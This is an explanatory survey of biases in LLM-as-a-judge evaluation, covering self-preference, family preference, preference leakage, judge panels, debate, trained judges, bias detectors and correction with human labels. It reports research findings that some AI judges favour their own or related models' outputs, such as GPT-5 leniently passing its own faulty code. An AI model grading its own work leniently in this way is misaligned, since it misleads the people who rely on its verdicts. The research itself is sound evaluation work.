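If familiarity fully explained self-preference, judges would not favour their own outputs over equally predictable ones. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested this on nine open models by looking only at the most predictable quarter of outputs. The false-pass ratio, where 1 means no self-preference, was 1.48 on code, 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. Self-preference remained on code but practically disappeared on the other two. The matching was rough, because a judge's own outputs may still have been the most predictable within that quarter. The other quarters contained too few of the judge's own outputs to be useful.

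The same study found that recognition made a larger difference on code, where the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. But a judge asked "did you write this?" may answer yes to code because it thinks the code is correct. Its approval would then explain the recognition, not the other way round.

Familiarity also overlaps with the other explanations. A text is predictable to a model partly because its style and conclusions are ones the model would have produced, so low perplexity may reflect shared preferences or shared errors.

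### Shared blind spots

If training has left a model with the mistaken belief that ice is the right treatment for a burn, it will recommend ice as an assistant and mark that recommendation correct as a judge. It would mark anyone else's answer the same way, so this is not favouritism, but its own answers benefit most because they are the most likely to contain the mistake. A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum post, *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, attributes this to the judge having to answer the question itself, at least implicitly, before it can check another answer. Two attempts by the same model will agree more often than attempts by two different models.

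A simpler problem is that a model often gets a question wrong because the question is hard for it, and then it may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one either. If it guesses, it will pick its own wrong answer about half the time. Looking only at the answers that lost can therefore make a judge seem very biased. In Wataoka and colleagues' data, people preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 pairs and GPT-4 preferred it in 2,012, a difference of about 2 percentage points. But GPT-4 agreed with people on 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred its answer and only 42.5% of those where they preferred the other answer, which gives it a bias score of 0.52 out of a possible 1.

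Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate guessing from self-preference with a control:

1. They take a question that the judge answered wrongly and a competitor answered correctly, and measure the probability that the judge votes for its own answer.
2. They replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measure the probability again.
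3. They subtract the second figure from the first. The question is just as hard in both cases, so the difference is the extra support that the judge gives to its own answer.

On reading comprehension, Llama 4 Scout voted for its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time, only 6.5 percentage points more often than it voted for other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time, 7.6 points less often than for other models'. Across experiments with 16 models, controlling for votes for other models' wrong answers accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

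The remaining tenth still matters for some judges. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the extra support on everyday instructions was about zero for the two smallest models, 4.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 11.9 points for the 32-billion-parameter model. Weak judges guess a lot, so the control removes nearly all of their apparent self-preference, while stronger judges seem to have more real self-preference left. GPT-5's leniency towards its own faulty code fits this pattern.

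The control also doesn't resolve the burn example. It compares answers that are both wrong, but not necessarily in the same way, so a judge that rates ice as correct will prefer its own answer to one that recommends butter, even without favouritism. To separate the two explanations, the judge's answer would have to be compared with one from an unrelated model that makes the same mistake.

Mahbub and Feng found signs of such shared beliefs. After their success with synonyms, they had the judge paraphrase the competitor's answer so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected this to remove the remaining self-preference, but recognition and self-preference both increased. With the style equalised, the judges apparently favoured the answer whose conclusion they agreed with. The Decoder reports experiments that showed a similar pattern between different models. Judges tended to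 favour models that make errors similar to their own.

### Shared taste

Many answers contain no errors, but a judge may still favour the one written in its own style. In one example from Wataoka and colleagues' data, the user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that, as a language model, it couldn't see the objects around the user, then gave a list. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave only a list. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the direct answer, but GPT-4 preferred the one with the disclaimer. Its training had presumably rewarded such disclaimers, which would affect both how it writes and which answers it prefers.

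A judge sometimes prefers an answer explained in its own words, even when it disagrees with the conclusion. Mahbub and Feng paired a competitor's correct choice with an explanation written by the judge, and the judge's wrong choice with the competitor's explanation. The three larger models became more likely to pick the correct choice, even though they had originally rejected it. The two smaller models didn't, and their accuracy fell. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) likewise finds that the style of the answers and the data used in the later stages of a judge's training influence self-preference.

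Style is the hardest explanation to test because the word can mean so many things. In a medical answer, it might include citing guidelines or hedging a diagnosis, which an expert may consider signs of quality. If the judge values citations more than physicians do, the excess is bias, but it would benefit any model that cites a lot, related to the judge or not.

### Labels that name the author

The experiments so far concern what a judge can infer from the text. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead tested what happens when the prompt states who wrote the text, using ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

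To remove differences in writing style, Chae and colleagues had each model repeatedly choose 20 story ingredients from the same 200 prewritten sentences. All ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7. When the selections were unlabelled, seven of the ten rated their own higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for this and dropped two judges that gave almost everything the same score, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

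With all ten judges included, the same calculation gives 0.18 points. A more flexible version shows no clear average effect but large differences between judges, so some may still favour their own selections. Chae and colleagues also see the result as evidence against familiarity as an explanation. That seems too strong, because all the selections came from the same pool of sentences, and a judge's own selection was not necessarily easier for it to predict.

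In the second experiment, they paired selections that a judge had scored about equally and labelled each one for the judge as either "your own selection" or from "another language model". Half of these labels were false. Selections scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own, and the true author made practically no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, but in different ways. Compared with its scores for unlabelled selections, Claude Opus 4.7 added 0.28 points to those labelled as its own and left the others unchanged, while GPT-5.5 took 0.34 points off those labelled as another model's and left its "own" unchanged.

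Labels also affected the scores of full-length research proposals, though the effect was smaller. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

These results seem to conflict with those of Ansari and colleagues, whose judges favoured their own medical answers slightly less when they could see the models' names. But showing a judge a model's name is different from telling it that an answer is its own. The judge may not connect its product name with itself, and names carry reputations. Chae and colleagues cite an experiment with three commercial judges in which the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, regardless of the text's actual source.

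### What hiding the author can do

Removing names and labels is easy and prevents the judge from reacting to them. This matters most when a system has a model review its own draft, because the prompt often calls the draft "your answer". Presenting the draft as anonymous text in a new conversation would avoid the label, although Chae and colleagues did not test whether this works in practice.

Hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer leaves the text unchanged, so a judge can still respond to familiar wording, a style it also uses or a mistake it also makes. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced the preference but didn't eliminate it, and rewriting the answer completely made the preference worse. Rewriting also adds a model call for each answer, and in medicine even a synonym can change the meaning. Disguising the text won't help if the judge would itself recommend the wrong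 treatment, because hiding the treatment would leave nothing to judge.

### Relatives of the judge

If familiarity, blind spots and taste contribute to self-preference, a judge should also favour models that resemble it. Family preference is the tendency to overrate models from the judge's own developer or lineage.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured it with a crossed design, in which every judge assesses every pair of candidates. They used four families of open models and 194 prompts, showed each pair in both orders, and never let a judge assess its own answers. In this table, support is the average share of the vote that a family's answers received, with a tie counting as half:

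| Candidate family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

The lift, like the own-answer advantage in rank, compares different judges of the same answers, so the quality of the answers cancels out. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would show a bias of 16 points for Qwen's judge and none for Yi's, because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's were the worst.

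Like that measure, the lifts are slightly too high because the other judges favour their own relatives. If every judge favours its relatives by the same amount, the average lift of 6.7 points corresponds to about 5 points relative to a neutral judge (three quarters of 6.7). But more than half of the verdicts changed with the order of the answers and were counted as ties, which may have hidden some family preference.

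Familiarity seems to explain much of the effect. Answers from the judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2 for that judge, compared with about 4 for answers from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added perplexity to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61% but remained significant. They don't claim that familiarity causes 61% of the preference, because predictable text may differ in other ways. A general measure of similarity between texts didn't predict the verdicts, but it would have missed specific habits such as using lists or hedging.

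These models date from 2024, but current models also show family preference. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked answers from their own family more favourably than outside judges did, and that this preference was about as strong as their preference for their own answer alone. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), Koyama, Wada and colleagues found that models in some families favoured each other's image captions. They think reused components and overlapping training data may explain this.

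Judges don't always favour related models. On HealthBench, the two Llama 4 judges in the rubric study wrongly passed each other's failures less often than those of unrelated models, with ratios of 0.72 and 0.78. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, November 2026) reported on models trained to have different characters. A judge's character changed the scores it gave to identical stories, but judges favoured stories by their own character or family only slightly. Sharing a family with the author didn't help a judge recognise the author's character.

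### Preference leakage

Two models from different companies can also be related through their training data. Developers often train a model on answers written by a stronger one, which is called distillation. Suppose the company's old medical assistant runs on an open model trained on Claude's answers. If the company chooses Claude as a neutral judge between this assistant and the new one, which runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, the old assistant may have an advantage because it has learned Claude's phrasing and some of its mistakes.

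Li, Sun and colleagues named this problem in *Preference Leakage* (2025). *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* summarises their finding that judges can favour models trained on synthetic data the judges generated. Leakage is harder to spot than family preference because it can't be inferred from the models' names. It is also easy to cause by accident, since a team with access to one strong model will naturally use it both to write training examples and to grade the resulting model.

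### Choosing an unrelated judge

The company should start with a judge from a different developer than either assistant's model, and check that the judge didn't write any of their training data. The company can be sure about the data it generated itself, but probably not about the data the models' developers used. Most models are likely to be related to some degree through distillation or similar training data. How to measure this is an open question, so "unrelated" usually means that nobody knows of a connection.

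A judge's independence is less useful if its verdicts are often wrong. In the rubric study's coding tests, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of GPT-5 meant losing little accuracy, because it gave the correct verdict 95% of the time, nearly as often as GPT-5. On a specialised task, the best judge might be far more accurate than the others, and the company might reasonably accept some preference for related models in return for fewer errors overall. If the company is only comparing two prompts for the same model, a related judge is less of a problem, since any preference should help both versions about equally.

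The company's 500 expert labels provide a check that doesn't depend on knowing how anyone trained a model. Suppose there are no ties and the judge disagrees with the experts on 75 pairs. If it wrongly favours the new assistant on 50 of them and the old one on 25, it has overstated the new assistant's win rate by

(50 − 25) / 500 = 5 percentage points,

with a margin of about 3.4 points either way. The sample is large enough to reveal a bias of roughly the size that Awuni and colleagues found, whether it comes from kinship, leaked training data or something else. It would probably miss a bias of 2 points, which could still decide a close comparison.

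## Better prompts, panels of judges and trained judges

Using a judge from a different model family than the models it evaluates reduces family preference, and swapping the order of the answers reduces position bias, but neither reduces a bias toward bullet points. A better prompt, a panel of judges or special training could reduce several biases at once, but in practice these safeguards can weaken one bias and strengthen another, and some make judges agree more without making them more accurate.

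### Reasoning and criteria in the prompt

A prompt that demands a step-by-step analysis makes the judge compare the answers in writing before it commits to a verdict. A list of criteria should stop the judge from relying on one conspicuous feature, such as length. Soumik tested both ideas between April and June 2025 on the five judges from the padding and formatting tests. Each judge compared the MT-Bench and LLMBar pairs from the position-swap test in several ways, including these:

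- The plain prompt asked for a verdict and reasons.
- The reasoning prompt required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict.
- The criteria prompt asked for scores from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, along with a separate verdict.
- The combined strategy put the reasoning and the criteria into one prompt and added a position swap.

This table shows how often the verdicts matched the human labels, in percent:

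| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, reasoning | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, reasoning | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 |

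Claude improved the most. On MT-Bench, the combined strategy corrected 69 of its wrong verdicts and made 23 of its correct ones wrong, a net gain of 46 out of 400. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not improve significantly on that test set, though 400 pairs are too few to detect an improvement of less than 4 or 5 points.

Soumik's paper contradicts itself on how many of the MT-Bench gains remain significant after correcting for its 20 comparisons. One table marks three: the combined strategy for Claude and for Flash, and reasoning for Claude. Another table, which uses a different significance test, marks only the two combined results. Claude's gain from reasoning has a p-value of 0.0009 on one test and 0.004 on the other, and the threshold for the third-strongest of 20 results is 0.05/18, or about 0.0028. The discrepancy matters little, since reasoning also helped Claude on LLMBar, and by more.

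The effect of the reasoning is less clear. Claude called 98 of the 400 MT-Bench pairs a tie with the plain prompt, but only 14 with the reasoning prompt. Part of its gain may come from naming a winner more often rather than from judging the answers more accurately. If Claude also called many ties on LLMBar, where a tie always counts as wrong, this could explain some of the rise from 74% to 87%. A plain prompt that forbids ties would have been a useful comparison.

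The combined strategy did worse than reasoning alone for all five judges on LLMBar. Much of the loss probably comes from the swap, which turns conflicting verdicts into ties. The swap can't explain all of Llama's loss, because the criteria prompt alone, without a swap, lowered its accuracy from 66.5% to 58.5%. For the other four judges, the criteria changed accuracy by at most 2 points on either test set. Soumik also suggests that the richer prompt makes verdicts more consistent when the answers are swapped, which would produce fewer ties. The published counts support this only for Claude. The other judges produced at least as many ties with the combined strategy as with a swap alone.

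Prompts can also change the biases themselves. The reasoning prompt lowered the formatting score (0 means no preference for Markdown) from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. With the combined strategy, Gemini lost most of that improvement and Claude's score rose to 0.73, above its original 0.68. Both prompts made GPT-4o and Claude favour padded answers more, as described earlier.

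Soumik recommends reasoning as the default for an untested judge, and the table supports this, since reasoning didn't lower any judge's accuracy on either test set. Reasoning takes only one call, but it makes the reply longer. If output makes up 57% of the price of a call, as it did for GPT-5.4, doubling the length of the reply raises the price by 57%.

A little reasoning may be enough for a judge. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested reasoning effort on IFEval and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about as accurate at low effort as at high effort.

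### What a majority vote can fix

A panel is several judges whose verdicts are combined by vote or average. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%.

If the judges always make the same mistakes, the panel is right 80% of the time and the company has paid three times for one opinion. Real panels fall in between. If the judges stand or fall together on 40% of the items and err independently on the rest, the panel is right on

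0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 89.6% = 85.8%.

Verga and colleagues argued for panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). Their panels of smaller models from different families outperformed single large judges on six data sets, according to Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Kohli points out that they compared the panel with the average judge, which is easier to beat than the best one.

Self-preference is a natural target for a panel, because a judge's vote for its own answer decides the result only if the other judges are evenly split. The rubric study tested this with a majority vote of five judges from five families. The table gives the false-pass ratios on code, where 1 means that a model's own failures get through no more often than unrelated models' failures do:

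| Model that wrote the code | Ratio when it judges alone | Ratio with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The panel greatly reduced GPT-5's advantage but didn't remove it. The remaining differences between models may reflect how easy their bugs are to spot rather than favouritism. Gemma is weaker at programming, so its bugs are probably easier to spot, which would explain its ratio of 0.4, while GPT-5's are probably harder for every judge. On IFEval, the panel's ratios were mostly slightly lower than the individual judges', but none of the changes was statistically significant.

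The same study found direct evidence that judges share mistakes, which a majority vote can't correct when most of the judges make them. It looked at criteria that every model had failed, so "no" was always the right verdict. The five judges' occasional wrong passes tended to fall on the same items, rather than on different ones as they would have if the judges had erred independently. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement, was 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on code.

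### Nine judges and about two votes

Kohli measured how independent the judges in a large panel are of one another. Nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions from each of three collections in which 100 people had labelled every item. In MNLI and SNLI, the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the task is to choose between two hypotheses. Kohli counted the most common human label as correct. The test also included 1,000 pairs from RewardBench.

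For every two judges, Kohli calculated how strongly their errors correlate, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. If the average correlation is φ, a panel of k judges is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes, in the sense that the average of the panel's votes varies as much as the average of that many independent ones. On MNLI, φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 votes. The other three collections gave between 2.0 and 2.5. This is what the formula implies for the company with the medical assistants, at $0.015 per comparison and judge:

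| Judges on the panel | Independent votes if φ is 0.39 | Price of 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | $150 |
| 3 | 1.7 | $450 |
| 5 | 2.0 | $750 |
| 9 | 2.2 | $1,350 |

No number of judges would bring the total above 2.6 votes. The $900 between three judges and nine would buy 180 expert labels.

Kohli also simulated how accurate the panel would have been if judges with the same individual error patterns had voted independently:

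| Collection | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Nine independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge matched or beat the panel every time, but the comparison slightly favors the single judge because Kohli could identify it only after seeing the correct labels. Qwen3-32B was the best judge on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on SNLI, although the task is the same. On MNLI, Claude was right only 68% of the time, about as often as the average judge, and the panel beat that average by 4.5 points. A panel gives a team without labels reasonable protection against picking the wrong judge, but a team that has labels may do better to find the best judge and use it alone.

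The independent predictions may also set too high a standard. People disagree about many of the MNLI items, so the "correct" label is sometimes only the more popular one. All nine judges disagreed with that label on 51 of the 1,000 items, and in about half of those errors they answered "contradiction", which is correct for only a sixth of the items. The models may use that word more loosely than people do. RewardBench has fixed answers, but Land and Bikel showed that some of them are wrong, and a wrong answer makes good judges appear to have all made the same mistake. These problems don't excuse the panel's results on MNLI, because voting can't correct a misreading of the instructions that the judges share.

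Choosing judges from different companies makes their errors only slightly less correlated. The correlation was about 0.44 between two models from the same company and averaged 0.39 between models from different companies. The three pairs with the most similar errors all combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. A panel with only the best judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.9 independent votes, fewer than the full panel of nine. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro from the full panel raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, because Gemini's errors were mostly ones that other judges also made.

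More sophisticated ways of combining the judges' votes barely helped either. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy, and also the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement without knowing the right answers. These closed at most 11% of the gap to the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A method that learns from agreement tends to give more weight to judges who share a mistake, and on MNLI, Dawid–Skene did worse than a simple majority vote, at 70.7% against 72.0%.

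A unanimous verdict is more reliable than a split one, but less reliable than it would be if the judges were independent. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, and accuracy was 91% on those items and 63% on the rest. Unanimous verdicts were wrong about once in 11 cases, instead of the roughly once in 5,000 expected from independent judges.

One safeguard can also weaken another. When Kohli asked all nine judges to reason step by step, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46 and the panel's accuracy on MNLI fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature, which makes replies more random, had almost no effect.

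### Which judges sit on the panel

A panel can reintroduce the family preference it was meant to dilute. Awuni and colleagues used the majority verdict of four judges, one from each model family in their study, as a balanced reference. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates differed from that reference on 18.5% of comparisons. Family preference probably doesn't explain all of these differences, because changing a panel's members always alters some close verdicts. Dropping one family from the balanced panel changed between 2% and 13% of results, depending on the family.

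A balanced panel can still be inaccurate. On 266 pairs where two human annotators agreed, the balanced panel matched their verdict 57% of the time, compared with 42% for always guessing the most common verdict. These older judges had a strong position bias, so current models should do much better. A sensible rule for the company is to leave both assistants' model families off the panel or include one judge from each.

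### Letting judges argue

Judges can also read one another's reasoning before the final verdict. In principle, a critic could catch an error that the first judge overlooked. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested a simple version of this:

1. A judge scores both answers and explains its scores.
2. A critic reads this, criticises it and gives scores of its own. Its prompt encourages it to disagree.
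3. The judge keeps or revises its scores, and the exchange repeats for up to three rounds.

One round takes three calls instead of one, and three rounds take seven, each longer than the last because the transcript grows.

To look for bias, Ma and colleagues ran each debate on an ordinary pair of answers and again on an altered version, and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. They swapped the answers, padded one of them, claimed that most people prefer one of them, or told the judges to work through the task on their own first. All nine pairings of judge and critic became less consistent after one round of debate. On MT-Bench, consistency under swapped answers fell by 2 to 18 points. For DeepSeek-V3 debating a copy of itself, it fell from 82% to 72%, and two more rounds didn't restore it.

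Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. Debate did make the verdicts less stable, but the experiment can't separate bias from noise. A debate has more steps at which chance can change the outcome, so two debates about the same pair would sometimes end differently, and nobody measured how often. Instructions to disagree can also lead the judge to abandon good verdicts. A critic that objects only when it finds a real mistake might do less damage.

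A meta-judge did better. This is a model that reads the verdicts of several judges working separately and either picks the best one or writes its own. Overall consistency was within about 2% of a single judge's. With four judges and GPT-4o-mini writing the final verdict, consistency when the answers were swapped rose from 79% to 82% on MT-Bench and from 79% to 85% on a second data set. That is a modest gain for five model calls, compared with two for a position swap.

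The most encouraging result came when Ma and colleagues used a critic with PINE, a method that alters how a model processes its input so that the order of the answers has no effect. After three rounds with this critic, GPT-4o-mini kept its verdict on 83% of swapped pairs, compared with 79% without a critic and 65% with a copy of itself as critic. So the critic's biases seem to matter a great deal. However, PINE needs access to a model's internals and removes only position bias.

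### Judges trained for the job

Developers can train a model specifically to judge, rather than prompting a general one, by using examples of answers with human or machine verdicts. Such a model can be smaller and cheaper to run, and its owner controls when it changes. However, it may learn the format and patterns of its training examples and do badly on anything else. It also inherits any biases in those verdicts.

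Yang, Bao and colleagues, in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, compared two trained judges with an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B. One of the two, from Skywork, started as the same Llama model, so the comparison roughly shows what the extra training did. The other was Prometheus 2, an open model built for evaluation. Yang and colleagues altered each set of questions to tempt the judge: the wrong answer was much longer, came in a different place, had a claimed 90% of people behind it, or had a more cheerful tone. The table shows the percentage of right verdicts, except in the row on order, where it shows how often the judge was right both before and after the swap:

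| Temptation | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama, told to avoid the bias | Skywork | Prometheus 2 | Llama with a bias detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 56 | 58 | 59 | 23 | 94 |
| Order | 53 | 56 | 61 | 39 | 61 |
| Claimed majority | 66 | 66 | 66 | 1 | 71 |
| Tone | 86 | 86 | 61 | 36 | 90 |

Skywork's training helped somewhat with order bias, hardly helped with bias from length or a claimed majority, and made it 25 points worse on tone. The tone test used multiple-choice science questions with three or four options, while the other tests used pairs, so a judge trained on pairs may have struggled with the format more than with the tone. Prometheus 2 almost always followed the claimed majority. Both models reportedly did well on JudgeBench, so a good score there did not guarantee resistance to these biases, but two models are far too few to draw conclusions about trained judges in general.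 Adding a warning about the bias to Llama's prompt had almost no effect.

### A second model that looks for bias

The last column of that table shows Yang and colleagues' remedy, a separate detector model that checks the judge's verdicts for bias. The detector reads the question, the answers, the verdict and the name of the judge. It then writes an analysis, ending with "yes" if the verdict looks biased and "no" if it doesn't. After a "yes", the judge receives the analysis and decides again. This works with any judge, including closed models that outsiders can't retrain.

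To train the detector, Yang and colleagues collected judges' verdicts on altered questions. They labelled a verdict as biased if the judge had been right on the ordinary version of the question and wrong on the altered one, and as unbiased otherwise. A stronger reasoning model then analysed verdicts of both kinds, and they kept about 1,670 analyses whose conclusion matched the label. A detector trained only on "yes" and "no" labels, without the analyses, seemed to do well. But when they rebuilt the length test so that the longer answer was always right, its accuracy fell to zero, apparently because it had learned that short answers are correct. The detector trained on the analyses remained accurate on the rebuilt test.

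In Yang and colleagues' own tests, a detector with 8 billion parameters raised accuracy by an average of 18.5 points across eight judges, excluding the order test. The largest gains were on the length test, where Llama 3.1 8B rose from 20% to 92%. I doubt that all of this improvement comes from removing bias. The questions in that test were school mathematics problems, and the correct answer was only a number while the wrong one was a full worked solution. A detector that reasons well can solve the problem and, in effect, give the judge the answer. GPT-4o's results fit this suspicion. It scored 72% alone, 76% when it saw only the detector's "yes" or "no", and 91% when it saw the full analysis. The detector is still useful, but using a stronger judge might be a simpler way to get the same improvement.

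The gains were much smaller on questions from LLMBar and JudgeBench, which other researchers had written. The 8-billion-parameter detector added 1 to 2 points on average, and a 14-billion-parameter version added 5 to 11.

Detectors can also raise false alarms. The larger detector classified 83% of verdicts correctly on a test set in which half were biased. If only 100 of 1,000 verdicts were biased and the detector were right 83% of the time on both kinds, it would flag 83 biased verdicts and 153 sound ones, so about two thirds of its warnings would be wrong. The damage would depend on how often the judge changes sound verdicts in response to a mistaken but well-argued analysis. Larger models such as GPT-4o kept their verdict more often after a warning, which protects sound verdicts but leaves more biased ones uncorrected.

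The detector added about 1.5 seconds per verdict and, with GPT-4o as the judge, about $0.0024. That adds about 16% to the cost of a $0.015 comparison but more than triples the cost of a $0.001 one. Yang and colleagues didn't test it on self-preference or formatting.

### Pulling judges towards a consensus

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, try to correct judges without any human labels by adjusting their scores towards what the judges collectively think. Ten models answered 500 prompts from Arena-Hard and judged one another's answers in pairs. Each judge's verdicts produced a set of Elo ratings, which work as in chess. After every comparison, a model's rating changes according to

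new rating = old rating + K(r − p)

where r is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, p is the chance of winning that the current ratings imply, and K sets how much one comparison counts.

Normally K is the same for every comparison. In UDA, a small neural network sets K for each comparison and replaces r with a number between 0 and 1, based on how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer. Suppose two models have equal ratings, so p is 0.5. With K at 32, a win is worth 16 points. If the winning answer closely resembles the judge's own, the network might set K to 16 and r to 0.7, and the win is worth 16 × 0.2 = 3.2 points. Zhang and colleagues trained the network to bring each judge's ratings close to the average of all ten judges.

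They then applied it, without retraining, to 100 new prompts with human labels. The spread between judges' ratings fell by 63%, and the average correlation between a judge's ratings and the human ones rose from 0.65 to 0.81. But the plain average of all ten judges' ratings, with no neural network, correlated with the human ratings at 0.89, so averaging is the better choice for anyone who already has ten judges' verdicts. UDA makes more sense for getting part of a panel's benefit from one judge, though that judge still has to answer every question itself so that the network has something to compare.

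Moving towards the average works when the judges' biases point in different directions. If one judge rates an assistant half a point too high and another half a point too low, their average is right. It fails when most of the biases point the same way. Suppose an assistant that writes in bullet points deserves a 7.0. Four judges like bullet points and give it 7.5, and a fifth correctly gives it 7.0, so the average is 7.4. If all five move to 7.4, they agree, but the first four are each wrong by 0.4 instead of 0.5, the fifth is now wrong by 0.4 too, and the total error is still 2.0 points.

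This is a realistic worry, since four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred Markdown. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when most judges share a bias and that it may make very accurate judges worse. They also offer a proof that, in a simplified version of the method, the judges' total bias can't increase, though the example shows that it won't necessarily fall.

One of their experiments shows that agreement between judges can be misleading without human labels to check it against. When they removed the information about the judge's own answer and retrained the network, the judges agreed slightly more than with the full version, but their correlation with human ratings dropped to 0.51, well below the 0.65 of the uncorrected judges.

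## Correcting machine verdicts with a small set of human labels

A sample of human labels can reveal a bias that all the judges share and show roughly how much to subtract. But the corrected result is limited mostly by the size of the human sample, which removes much of the apparent saving from machine verdicts.

### Why more verdicts don't help

Suppose the company with the two medical assistants asks its judge whether each answer is medically acceptable, instead of comparing answers in pairs. The judge passes 90% of good answers. It also wrongly passes 30% of bad ones, or 40% if they come from its own model family, as the new assistant's do. If experts read everything, they would find that 60% of the new assistant's answers and 64% of the old one's are good. The judge's pass rates are

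- new assistant: 0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 40% = 70.0%
- old assistant: 0.64 × 90% + 0.36 × 30% = 68.4%

so the worse assistant comes out ahead.

For an average over n verdicts,

expected squared error = bias² + variance / n

where the bias is the gap between the judge's long-run pass rate and the true rate, and the variance is that of a single verdict. For the new assistant, the bias is 10 points and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Only the second term shrinks as the company buys more verdicts:

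| Verdicts per assistant | Typical error in the new assistant's score | Chance that the new assistant ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.0 points | 60% |
| 1,000 | 10.1 points | 78% |
| 10,000 | 10.0 points | 99% |

If we treat the experts' labels as the truth, they have no bias, and each has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Since 0.24 / 24 = 0.1², 24 expert labels would measure the new assistant's quality as accurately as an unlimited number of this judge's verdicts.

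The ranking is wrong only because the judge's bias differs between the two assistants. If the judge had passed 30% of bad answers from both, the new one would have scored 66.0%, behind the old one's 68.4%. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) simulated a judge that had the right answer to only 60% of the questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and otherwise picked a wrong option at random. It still ranked the models almost perfectly, because its errors did not depend on which model it was marking.

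They also describe a case where the ranking reverses. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. One model gets those 80 right plus 5 more, and another gets them right plus 10 more. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, each extra correct answer counts as a mistake, so the first model scores 95 and the second, which is better, scores 90. A judge can therefore be least useful for evaluating models that have just overtaken it, which are the ones people most want to evaluate.

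### Working back from known error rates

If the judge's error rates are known, a little algebra removes the bias. Let t be the share of good answers that the judge passes, f the share of bad answers that it passes, and θ the true share of good answers. The observed pass rate is

p = θt + (1 − θ)f = f + θ(t − f)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (t − f).

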